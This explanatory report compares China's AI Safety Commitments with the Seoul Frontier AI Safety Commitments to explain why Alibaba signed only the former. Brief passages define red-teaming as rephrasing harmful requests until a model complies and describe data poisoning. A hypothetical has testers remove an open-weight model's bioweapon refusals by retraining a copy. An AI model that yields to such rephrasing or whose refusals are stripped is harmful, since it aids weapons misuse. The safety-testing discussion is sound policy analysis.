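# Why Alibaba signed China's AI safety commitments but not the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

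## The two pledges and where Alibaba stands

Alibaba is a Chinese technology company with businesses in online shopping, cloud computing and artificial intelligence, including the Qwen family of AI models. In December 2024, Alibaba and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, the Chinese Commitments for short), a voluntary pledge on managing the risks of their AI systems. The British and South Korean governments had already announced a similar voluntary pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed it that day. Alibaba was not among them, and it had still not signed by 3 June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of AI developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

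The two pledges are closely related, which makes it harder to explain why Alibaba signed only the Chinese one. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar promises in both, sometimes in identical words, and thought it likely that the Chinese drafters had worked directly from the Seoul text. Companies could also sign both. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that now also goes by Z.ai, did so, first in Seoul and then in China. Alibaba has given no known public reason for signing only the Chinese pledge, so any account of its motives is an inference from who signed what, when, and at whose invitation.

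### Alibaba and its Qwen models

Alibaba Group was founded in 1999. Its shopping platforms serve about a billion consumers in China and more than 300 million abroad, according to a company profile in China Daily (2025). The group also has logistics, entertainment and local-service businesses. The Future of Life Institute treats the group's cloud computing arm as the developer of Qwen and grades it under the name Alibaba Cloud.

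Qwen's reach comes largely from *open weights*. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a developer who opens them lets anyone download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot undo the release. By August 2026 Qwen had become the most downloaded open model family in the world, with more than 3 billion downloads, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). On Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, people downloaded Qwen models about 2.05 billion times in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba had by then released more than 460 open models, and outside developers had built over 300,000 others from them.

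On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports mixed scores. On one coding test the model scored 75.7, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, at 74.2. On another it scored 48.5, behind both Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1, from its Chinese rival Moonshot AI, at 67.2. Alibaba is thus close to the leading developers in capability, and its open models are more widespread than any of theirs, so its absence from an international safety pledge matters more than a small company's would.

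The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists its signatories by legal name, and Alibaba's entry is Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd. Ant Group, a payments and financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, signed separately as Ant Technology Group Co., Ltd., so its signature is not a second one by Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud is not listed, and the text has no clause on whether one company's signature covers the rest of its group. This matters little legally because the pledge is voluntary, but it leaves some doubt about which part of Alibaba should show that it is keeping the commitments.

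### The terms the pledges rely on

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models have improved since ministers met in Seoul, so the systems that counted as frontier then no longer do.

A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer publishes the severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do if a model poses them. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company that signed in Seoul agreed to publish one, according to the UK government press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

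Such a framework is built around *risk thresholds*, which are levels of risk, fixed in advance, that the developer says it will not exceed without sufficient safeguards. Developers tend to describe a threshold as something a model can do, such as help someone acquire a chemical or biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR, found that most published policies set out dangerous capabilities and then compare test results with them to see whether a model has reached a threshold. The Seoul signatories agreed that, in the extreme case, crossing a threshold would mean not developing or deploying the model at all.

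*Red-teaming* is testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully, for instance by posing as a user who wants help with an attack and rephrasing the request until the model complies. It can reveal a danger, but a company that promises to red-team its models has not thereby promised any particular response, such as withholding a model.

### The summits that produced the Seoul Commitments

The Seoul Commitments came out of a series of international meetings on AI that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 governments, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration. A minister told the UK Parliament that the signatories had acknowledged the need to act on the risks of frontier AI and agreed to work together. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Alibaba and Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, among the confirmed attendees. Unfamiliarity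 with the series therefore does not explain Alibaba's absence from the Seoul list six months later.

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and announced the company pledge on the first day. On the second day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in a separate statement to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The law firm Freshfields noted that China did not join that statement. The organisers had wanted Chinese companies to join the pledge, and Singer reports that they approached several before the summit. He does not say which, so it is unknown whether Alibaba declined an invitation or never received one.

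France and India led the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit was the deadline for the Seoul signatories' frameworks, but its emphasis had shifted towards economic development. According to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, China sent a vice premier and signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain declined to sign. A fourth summit followed in Delhi in 2026.

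The AI summit series has never had a permanent organisation. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) says it still depends on informal arrangements, an ad hoc secretariat and whatever agenda each host chooses. No body is therefore clearly responsible for maintaining the Seoul Commitments. The UK government keeps the list of signatories on its website, where the last recorded update to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated 7 February 2025.

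### The Chinese bodies behind the domestic pledge

The chain of authority is shorter on the Chinese side. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), a central government ministry, oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that does research for the ministry and tests AI systems. CAICT runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body that launched the Chinese Commitments. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. Singer describes the AIIA as a consortium that MIIT guides.

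A company that signs the Chinese Commitments therefore makes a promise to its own industry association, but the people who administer the promise work for an institute of the ministry. The pledge is still not law, and Concordia AI points out that it has no binding means of enforcement. But the ministry connection means that a large Chinese technology company will deal with the body asking for signatures again on other business.

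The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that its founders present as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries. It launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit, two months after the original pledge, and so had no part in it. Concordia AI lists universities, state-backed laboratories and two think tanks as founding members, but no AI companies. Both think tanks, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, are under MIIT.

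It is less clear whom CnAISDA answers to. Its leaders say the government supports it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), who drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They place its intellectual centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where it also has its address and telephone number, and describe its main work as representing China in international discussions of AI risk. When they wrote, in June 2025, it showed few signs of taking on domestic model testing, which its British and American counterparts do. A month later, CAICT led CnAISDA's members in revising and reissuing the Chinese Commitments.

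### Timeline

- 21 May 2024: Britain and South Korea announce the Seoul Commitments with 16 companies. Zhipu AI is the only Chinese signatory.
- 24 December 2024: Alibaba and 16 other companies sign the Chinese Commitments.
- 7 February 2025: The British government adds four companies to the Seoul list, bringing it to 20. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, names them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, both of which had signed the Chinese Commitments in December.
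- 26 July 2025: CAICT and other members of CnAISDA release the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 revision) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It rewrites the sixth Chinese commitment and adds a seventh.
- November 2025: The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Alibaba Cloud as "Not Signed" on the Seoul Commitments, the same finding it reaches on evidence up to June 2026.
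- 4 November 2026: Alibaba, Ant, Tencent, CAICT and others publish a self-discipline convention on AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

The companies probably signed the pledge on 24 December, a date that comes mainly from Concordia AI. Singer, writing the following month, says only that they signed in December. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates its English copy 1 December, but that is probably a placeholder for the month.

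The agents convention of November 2026 is a new document and amends neither pledge. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports 20 founding organisations and eight measures, ranging from security defences and user protection to faster adoption of agents across industry. *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial outlet Caijing, describes the convention as a step in carrying out a state policy document on agents that calls for stronger industry self-discipline. Alibaba helped draft the convention, so almost two years after the Chinese Commitments it was still willing to make voluntary promises at home alongside CAICT. There is no sign that it had joined the Seoul list in the meantime.

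### Three possible explanations

Three explanations could account for this record, and more than one may be true. The Chinese state may have steered Alibaba by backing the domestic pledge through MIIT's institutions while giving companies little encouragement to sign one sponsored by foreign governments. Alibaba may have judged the Seoul Commitments bad for business, since a promise to withhold models that cross a risk threshold fits poorly with releasing open weights, which nobody can recall. Or the company may have had too little reason to sign the Seoul Commitments, if doing so offered little reward and there was no penalty for declining.

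## What each pledge requires

Companies that sign either pledge promise to test their models, put people in charge of safety and tell the public what their models can and cannot do. Those that signed in Seoul also promised to set limits on severe risk and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within those limits. The Chinese Commitments contain no such promise, but they are more detailed on data and computer security. They also have a line on open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not cover.

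### The Seoul Commitments

The Seoul commitments, published by the UK government, have a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes", and some definitions. They apply only to frontier AI, so they don't cover a signatory's weaker models, and a company that trails the leaders could argue that they require nothing of it.

Outcome 1, on managing risk, takes up five of the eight paragraphs. Signatories assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards hold up against foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they should also take account of outside evaluations, including any by their own governments.

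Each company then sets thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to check whether a model has crossed it. The pledge doesn't list the severe risks, so the choice is largely the company's. The UK government's press release gives misuse by "bad actors" as an example.

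Signatories also monitor how close a model is to a threshold, and explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep its risks below that threshold. Once a model meets or exceeds the threshold, the company follows a process set out in advance, and continues developing or deploying the model only if it judges that safeguards will bring the remaining risk back below the threshold. If safeguards cannot do this, the company must "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strictest promise in either pledge, but the company sets the threshold itself. It may also change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. The last paragraph of Outcome 1 commits signatories to keep investing in their ability to do all this, including by checking whether their safeguards are adequate and finding more where needed.

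Outcome 2 covers internal accountability. Signatories assign roles and responsibilities for keeping the earlier promises, provide enough resources, and keep their governance under review.

Under Outcome 3 of the Seoul commitments, signatories report publicly on how they are carrying out the pledge. They may leave out information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm of revealing it outweighs the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, where appropriate. They also explain what part, if any, governments, academics, civil society and the public play in assessing their models and safety frameworks.

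A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, so Alibaba's is China's. If Alibaba had signed the Seoul commitments, it would not have had to consult the British or South Korean government on its thresholds or give either confidential information.

The preamble to the Seoul commitments sets the Paris summit as the deadline for each signatory's safety framework. Many companies did not comply, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledge. The original text sets no separate deadline for later signatories, so it is unclear how soon Alibaba would have to publish a framework if it signed now.

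The preamble also commits signatories to eight existing "best practices". They include red-teaming by both staff and outsiders, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

### The Chinese Commitments

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) is an English version of the December 2024 pledge. The pledge has a preamble and six commitments, none limited to frontier models. In the preamble, the companies present safety as supporting "high-quality development" and accept oversight by "all stakeholders", but they don't specify who the stakeholders are or how they would exercise that oversight.

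The first commitment is for each company to appoint a leader for AI safety, set up specialised teams, manage risk throughout a system's development and use, and set "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese phrase (符合实际需求的安全风险基线) is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", which leaves the company even more latitude. A baseline could work like a Seoul threshold, but the company need not publish it, explain it or take any particular step when a model fails to meet it. The commitment also covers "appropriate safety measures" for companies' open-source projects, but gives no examples.

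The second commitment requires expert teams to red-team models before the company releases or updates them. The Seoul text is less specific about updates. For large models, testing should concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where a faulty product could harm customers. The list does not include weapons or cyberattacks.

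The third commitment, on data, requires companies to look for and deal with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. It also requires them to encrypt the data their services handle, restrict access to it, and prevent models from revealing business secrets or users' private information.

The fourth extends this to the hardware and software that AI systems run on. Companies monitor these systems and run regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. They also prepare a response plan that assigns responsibility for incidents and provides for improvements afterwards.

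The fifth pledge, on transparency, commits companies to disclose their safety measures and describe each model's capabilities, suitable fields of use and limits. They may warn the public of risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. The pledge sets no deadline and doesn't require a single document like a safety framework, so a few lines in a service agreement might satisfy the part about risks.

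The sixth commitment is to research safety at the frontier. In the 2024 version, companies promised to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents and embodied intelligence (AI that operates robots or other physical machines). They also promised to share their findings and build systems that help with pressing social problems.

### The 2025 revision

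The sixth commitment changed most in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Signatories now promise to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the new version no longer mentions agents or embodied AI and leaves the frontier risks undefined. The revision is stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control, because it removes the reference to "uncontrollable elements", which was the pledge's only mention of AI escaping human control.

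At the session where CAICT and its partners released the revision, CAICT president Yu Xiaohui warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new clause's "high-risk scenarios" may refer to such misuse, but its wording does not commit companies to test for it.

A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation. Companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety and to share what they learn about identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise public education and skills training to narrow the gap between countries and people that have access to AI and those that don't. Signing the Seoul Commitments would fit this commitment, but a company can keep it without signing them.

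The first five commitments are unchanged in substance. It is less certain whether Alibaba has formally accepted the rest. The revision came out in the name of CnAISDA's members and lists no companies, though CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies to implement it. Concordia AI found five new signatories on the pledge's website alongside the original 17, which suggests the organisers carried the earlier signatures over. So Alibaba is probably a party to the new wording, even if it never signed it separately. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter up to 29 October 2026 mention no further revision.

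### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese Commitments, with 2025 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier AI only | AI systems in general, with extra testing for large models |
| Testing | Risk assessment before deployment; red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Red-teaming before each release or update; no explicit role for outside testers |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for severe risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines, with no duty to publish them |
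| Risk that safeguards cannot reduce | No development or deployment | No specific rule; since 2025, a general promise to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios |
| Responsibility inside the company | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and specialised teams |
| Public disclosure | A safety framework, reports on its use, and models' capabilities and limits | Safety measures, and models' capabilities, limits and risks |
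| Deadline | Framework due by the Paris summit | None |
| Training and user data | No specific duties | Action against poisoning; encryption and access controls |
| Computer security | Protection of unreleased weights; encouragement for outsiders to report flaws | Monitoring, penetration tests and an incident plan |
| Open-source releases | No specific clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| AI-generated content | Tools to help users recognise it | No clause |
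| Research | Risks to society | Agents and embodied AI in 2024; misuse in frontier fields since 2025 |
| International cooperation | Contribution to best practice and international standards | Global dialogue and shared experience, since 2025 |

The Chinese pledge is broader because it covers ordinary commercial systems and the computers they run on, but the Seoul pledge is much more demanding for the most dangerous models. A company could keep every Chinese commitment without telling the public what level of risk would make it withhold a model.

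### An open model with a risk its maker cannot reduce

Suppose a company plans to release the weights of a new model, and its tests show that the model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The company trains the model to refuse such requests. Its testers then remove the refusals by retraining a copy, as anyone who downloaded the weights could. The company tries other safeguards, and they fail too.

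Under the Seoul Commitments, the company would first have to decide whether the model counts as frontier AI. If it is well behind the best models, the pledge does not apply, however dangerous the model is. If it does count, the risk assessment must cover foreseeable misuse and the effectiveness of safeguards, so the company cannot ignore the test in which the refusals failed. The company then compares the result with its threshold. Assuming that help with biological weapons on this scale exceeds the threshold, the company follows the process it set out in advance, finds that it cannot bring the risk down, and must not release the model or develop it further.

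The Seoul text has no clause on open weights and does not define "deploy", but letting anyone download and run a model is surely a way of deploying it. A company might still be able to offer the model on its own servers if screening every request made it safe, since a threshold can take account of the setting in which people use a model. In this example, screening fails as well, so the model stays unreleased. The company must then protect the weights from theft. It also reports publicly on how it carried out the pledge, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and should share those details with trusted actors where appropriate.

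The company could try to avoid these requirements by setting a very high threshold or by rewriting its framework after seeing the results. Either would violate the spirit of the pledge, though perhaps not its letter. It would at least be visible, because the company has to explain its thresholds and any later changes to its approach.

Under the Chinese Commitments of 2024, the company's safety team identifies the danger and follows whatever process the company has for reducing it. The company red-teams the model before release, as the second commitment requires. It must also take "appropriate" measures for an open-source release. A critic could say that the only appropriate measure is to keep the weights private, and the company could answer that it had trained the model to refuse and banned weapons work in the licence. The wording would not settle the dispute. The commitments on data and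 infrastructure have little bearing on the decision. Under the transparency commitment, the company warns the public of the risk. It could then release the model and plausibly claim to have kept all six commitments.

That would be harder to maintain under the 2025 revision. Making a biological weapon is a high-risk scenario on any reasonable reading, and a company that has promised to prevent such abuse can hardly publish a tool for it. But the company would have to infer this from a general promise, because the revision doesn't specifically forbid the release.

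CAICT gave firmer advice in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Governance Report* (人工智能风险治理报告, 2024), published in the same month as the original pledge. The report recommends that companies sort risks by priority and respond accordingly. If a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular application and the company cannot soon reduce it, the report advises delaying or cancelling deployment. It also recommends that companies compare the risk that remains after safeguards with the level they have decided to accept. This guidance is close to the reasoning behind the Seoul thresholds, but companies did not promise to follow it when they signed the Chinese Commitments.

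### Was the Chinese text modelled on Seoul?

Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the most detailed case that the Chinese pledge was a domestic version of Seoul's. He points out that companies in both pledges promise red-teaming, internal safety structures, openness about models' capabilities and limitations, more research on risk, and AI that helps solve global problems. Both pledges also rely on industry self-regulation. He sees a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. AI Frontiers also describes the Chinese pledge as closely mirroring Seoul, but doesn't compare the two clause by clause.

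Much of the language that the Chinese commitments share with the Seoul pledge is older than the Seoul pledge. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contains the same eight best practices as the Seoul preamble, in the same order and often in the same words. The UK government acknowledged in its press release that the Seoul Commitments built on this American pledge. The Chinese companies' promise to describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations could therefore have come from either the American pledge or the Seoul one.

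In places the Chinese text is closer to the American pledge than to the Seoul one. The White House pledge has companies study "harmful bias and discrimination" and help with "society's greatest challenges". The 2024 Chinese commitment on research also refers to bias, discrimination and challenges facing society. The Seoul text mentions neither bias nor discrimination, and refers to the "world's" challenges. CAICT knew of the American pledge, since its risk report counts 16 companies that had signed it by November 2024.

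Translation further weakens the argument from identical wording. The Seoul pledge was drafted in English and the Chinese pledge has a Chinese version, so exact matches may partly reflect the translator's choices. In the English preamble of the CnAISDA revision, for example, self-discipline is essential for gaining the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese phrase is 社会信任, the trust of society. The phrase about red-teaming for severe threats also occurs only in the Seoul text, although Singer describes both pledges as promising such testing.

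Some similarities do point to Seoul in particular. The first Chinese commitment combines risk management throughout a system's life, a stated process for reducing risks and clear responsibility within the company. Outcomes 1 and 2 of the Seoul pledge combine the same three elements, and nothing in the American pledge is as close. But these elements could also have come from Chinese sources. According to CAICT's risk report, the institute and the AIIA had issued an AI risk management system in December 2023, before the Seoul summit. The AIIA also had experience with voluntary pledges, having released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in May 2019, according to New America's *Translation* (2019).

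CAICT's risk report is the best evidence that the drafters knew the Seoul text. It describes the Seoul pledge accurately, including the promise to halt development and deployment when risks are too great, and calls the Seoul limits 风险阈值 ("risk thresholds"). The Chinese pledge instead uses 基线 ("baseline") and has no promise to halt. CAICT, the institute behind the Chinese pledge, therefore knew of the stricter model when the companies signed a looser one. The drafters most likely drew on Seoul along with American and Chinese precedents and left out Seoul's central promise on purpose, although no known drafting record confirms this.

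Singer suggests that strict red lines were left out because they might have looked like overregulation. The Chinese government wanted AI to strengthen the economy and was trying to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown. This explanation is plausible but unproven. CAICT was willing to recommend cancelling a deployment in its own report, so the idea was evidently acceptable, but CAICT may have been reluctant to ask 17 companies to promise this publicly. Concordia AI reports that after the companies signed, CAICT asked how they were keeping the pledge and referred them to the safety frameworks of two foreign companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

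### Does signing one mean accepting the other?

Keeping the Chinese Commitments does not satisfy the Seoul ones, even if the Chinese drafters worked from the Seoul text. Neither pledge has a clause recognising the other. A company that fully kept the Chinese Commitments would already have a safety team, a testing programme and some public documentation. To meet the Seoul terms, it would still have to define thresholds for severe risk, publish a framework and promise to withhold any model it could not make safe enough. A Seoul signatory joining the Chinese pledge would also take on new duties, mainly over data and infrastructure.

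MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list less than two months after signing the Chinese Commitments, which would have been pointless if the Chinese pledge had already covered the Seoul one. Singer had hoped that the Chinese pledge would lead more companies to sign the Seoul commitments too, but Alibaba had not done so by June 2026. Its signature on the Chinese Commitments is evidence that it accepts testing before release and public warnings about risk, but not that it would accept a published limit beyond which it must withhold a Qwen model.

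## Who signed, who did not, and what an absence shows

Like most signatories of the Chinese Commitments, Alibaba has not signed the Seoul Commitments. Of the first 17 signatories, only Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both.

### The two lists

The UK government's website lists the original Seoul signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

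Some of the registered names on the China AI Industry Alliance's list are hard to recognise in English. "DeepQuest", for example, is a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name. Volcano Engine is the cloud computing business of ByteDance, which created TikTok.

| Company | Name on the Chinese list | Chinese Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | December 2024 | May 2024 |
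| MiniMax | Shanghai Xiyu Technology | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| 01.AI | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Alibaba | Alibaba (China) | December 2024 | Not signed |
| Ant Group | Ant Technology Group | December 2024 | Not signed |
| Baidu | Beijing Baidu Network Technology | December 2024 | Not signed |
| ByteDance | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | December 2024 | Not signed |
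| DeepSeek | Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research | December 2024 | Not signed |
| Huawei | Huawei Technologies | December 2024 | Not signed |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems | December 2024 | Not signed |
| iFlytek | iFlytek | December 2024 | Not signed |
| SenseTime | Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology | December 2024 | Not signed |
| Megvii | Beijing Megvii Technology | December 2024 | Not signed |
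| 4Paradigm | Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology | December 2024 | Not signed |
| 360 | 360 Security Technology | December 2024 | Not signed |
| China Telecom | China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology | December 2024 | Not signed |
| China Mobile | China Mobile Communications Group | December 2024 | Not signed |
| Moonshot AI | None | Not among the first 17 | Not signed |

Some of these absences are more informative than others. The Seoul Commitments apply only to frontier AI, so a cybersecurity company like 360 or a telephone operator like China Mobile had little reason to consider signing. The companies most comparable to Alibaba are those with their own large general-purpose models, mainly Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. None of them has signed the Seoul Commitments either.

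Moonshot AI is the most prominent company missing from both lists. In February 2026 China Daily listed it alongside DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese developers whose open-weight models were closing the gap with the leading closed ones. Xiaomi and Meituan, two large technology companies that also build models, are on neither list. Any of these three may have joined the Chinese pledge after the first 17 companies, as at least five others did. However, China Daily still counted 17 signatories in 2026.

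### The additions of February 2025

The four later companies joined the Seoul list without publicity. In its update log for 7 February 2025, the UK government recorded that it had added organisations but did not name them.

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose author attended side events in Paris, called this approach unusually low-profile, since the organisers made no public announcement. The newsletter dates the change to two days before the summit, but the official log records it three days before. MLex noticed the new names the same day and asked the British technology ministry about them, but got no reply. Zhipu had received much more attention in May 2024, when the UK government named it in the announcement and China Daily told readers in China that it had signed.

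It is unclear whether MiniMax and 01.AI approached the organisers or the organisers approached them. It is also unclear when either company agreed, because the log records only when the list changed. The companies may have found the Seoul pledge easier to accept because they had recently signed the Chinese Commitments, or the organisers may have wanted more names before the Paris summit.

Companies could still sign the commitments after the Seoul summit. Nvidia, like Alibaba, had attended the Bletchley summit in 2023 and was missing from both the Seoul participants list and the first 16 signatories. In January 2025 an observer could have drawn the same conclusions about both companies, but Nvidia had signed by February.

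### Alibaba's stakes in companies that signed

Alibaba had invested in at least two of the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list. MLex reports that Alibaba and Tencent backed MiniMax, and that Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi backed Zhipu. On the day the pledge was announced, The Hindu named Alibaba among Zhipu's investors.

Owning part of a company that signed the Seoul Commitments does not bind Alibaba to them. The reports do not say how large its stakes were or whether it had any influence over the start-ups' decisions about signing. The stakes make it very unlikely that Alibaba was unaware of the commitments, and suggest that it either had no strong objection to its start-ups signing or could not stop them. Alibaba's backing does not predict whether a start-up signed, since Moonshot, which Singer also calls "Alibaba-sponsored", did not. Tencent is in a similar position to Alibaba,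 having backed Zhipu and MiniMax without signing itself.

### Four things "did not sign" can mean

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found for the second time that Alibaba Cloud had not signed. This adds little to its first finding, because the institute cites the British government's page, which had not changed in between. A later signature could in principle be missing from both the page and the institute's findings, though Alibaba would have had strong reason to announce one.

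The Future of Life Institute's "Not Signed" label also doesn't show what happened. For a different pledge, the European Union's code of practice, the institute records that Meta "declined to sign" and that Alibaba Cloud has "no public stance". It doesn't make this distinction for the Seoul Commitments, so "Not Signed" could describe any of four situations.

The organisers may never have asked Alibaba to sign, but its absence from the summit is weak evidence of that. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, does not include Alibaba, and attendance seems to have been by invitation, since Concordia AI says it was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited. But Zhipu is not on the list either, and it signed, so the organisers were evidently collecting signatures from companies that did not attend.

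There are better reasons to think that somebody did approach Alibaba. Singer reports that the organisers approached unnamed Chinese companies after realising how much Chinese support would matter. He cites no source for this, though his employer, the Carnegie Endowment, took part in the summit. The UK government already had contacts at Alibaba from the Bletchley summit. Organisers looking for large Chinese developers would probably have approached Alibaba, but no known document confirms that they did.

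If they did ask, Alibaba may have declined, but there is no public refusal. Tencent took part in the Seoul summit and did not sign, so it almost certainly had the chance, but even that does not amount to a refusal, because it may have wanted more time. LG AI Research and SK Telecom, both from the host country, also attended without signing, so this was not limited to Chinese companies.

Alibaba may also have received a request to sign and not replied. It did not return the Future of Life Institute's safety survey in 2026, so not replying to a foreign organisation would be in character. But the comparison is loose, because a graded survey from a nonprofit is easier to ignore than a request from two governments. Mistral and xAI did not return the survey either, although both had signed in Seoul.

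Or Alibaba may not have decided. This is quite plausible for May 2024, because if the organisers turned to Chinese companies only shortly before the summit, a group as large as Alibaba might not have had time to get the text past its lawyers and product teams. Singer cautions that the low Chinese turnout was not necessarily due to lack of interest. Indecision is much less plausible for June 2026, because a company that has left a voluntary pledge undecided for two years has in practice chosen not to sign.

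If nobody asked Alibaba to sign, the organisers' decisions explain its absence in May 2024 better than the company's do. Alibaba would have needed a reason to refuse, but it might have ignored an invitation or delayed its answer merely from lack of interest.

Even specialists can read too much into a missing name. The 2025 revision of the Chinese commitments lists no companies, so DeepSeek may have had nothing to sign, but AI Frontiers described it as "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments in July 2025.

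### Later international pledges

Since then, Alibaba has had other opportunities to sign an international AI pledge and does not appear to have taken any. Most of these absences, however, are weak evidence of its view of the Seoul Commitments.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most demanding of the later pledges. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus xAI for the chapter on safety and security alone. Neither Alibaba nor any other leading Chinese developer signed. Signing is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but there are others, so not signing does not amount to rejecting the obligations. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments but not the EU code, so the code does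 not help distinguish Alibaba from them.

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian government announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names 11 of the participating companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Asianet Newsable (2026) puts the total at 13 "global and Indian" developers, which leaves two unnamed. Alibaba is probably not one of them, but the published names do not rule it out.

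Even a confirmed absence from the Indian pledge would mean little. The pledge covers how to measure AI's economic use and how to test models across languages and cultures, and it has no known equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model. The setting also made a Chinese company's signature unlikely. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) contrasts the limited Chinese presence with more visible American and allied delegations. Fortune (2026) reports that on the sidelines of the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains that aims to counter Chinese AI efforts.

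The Future of Life Institute also checks whether companies have filed a report under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which developers answer a questionnaire about their safety practices. Alibaba Cloud has not filed one, and the institute notes that the company is not based in a G7 country.

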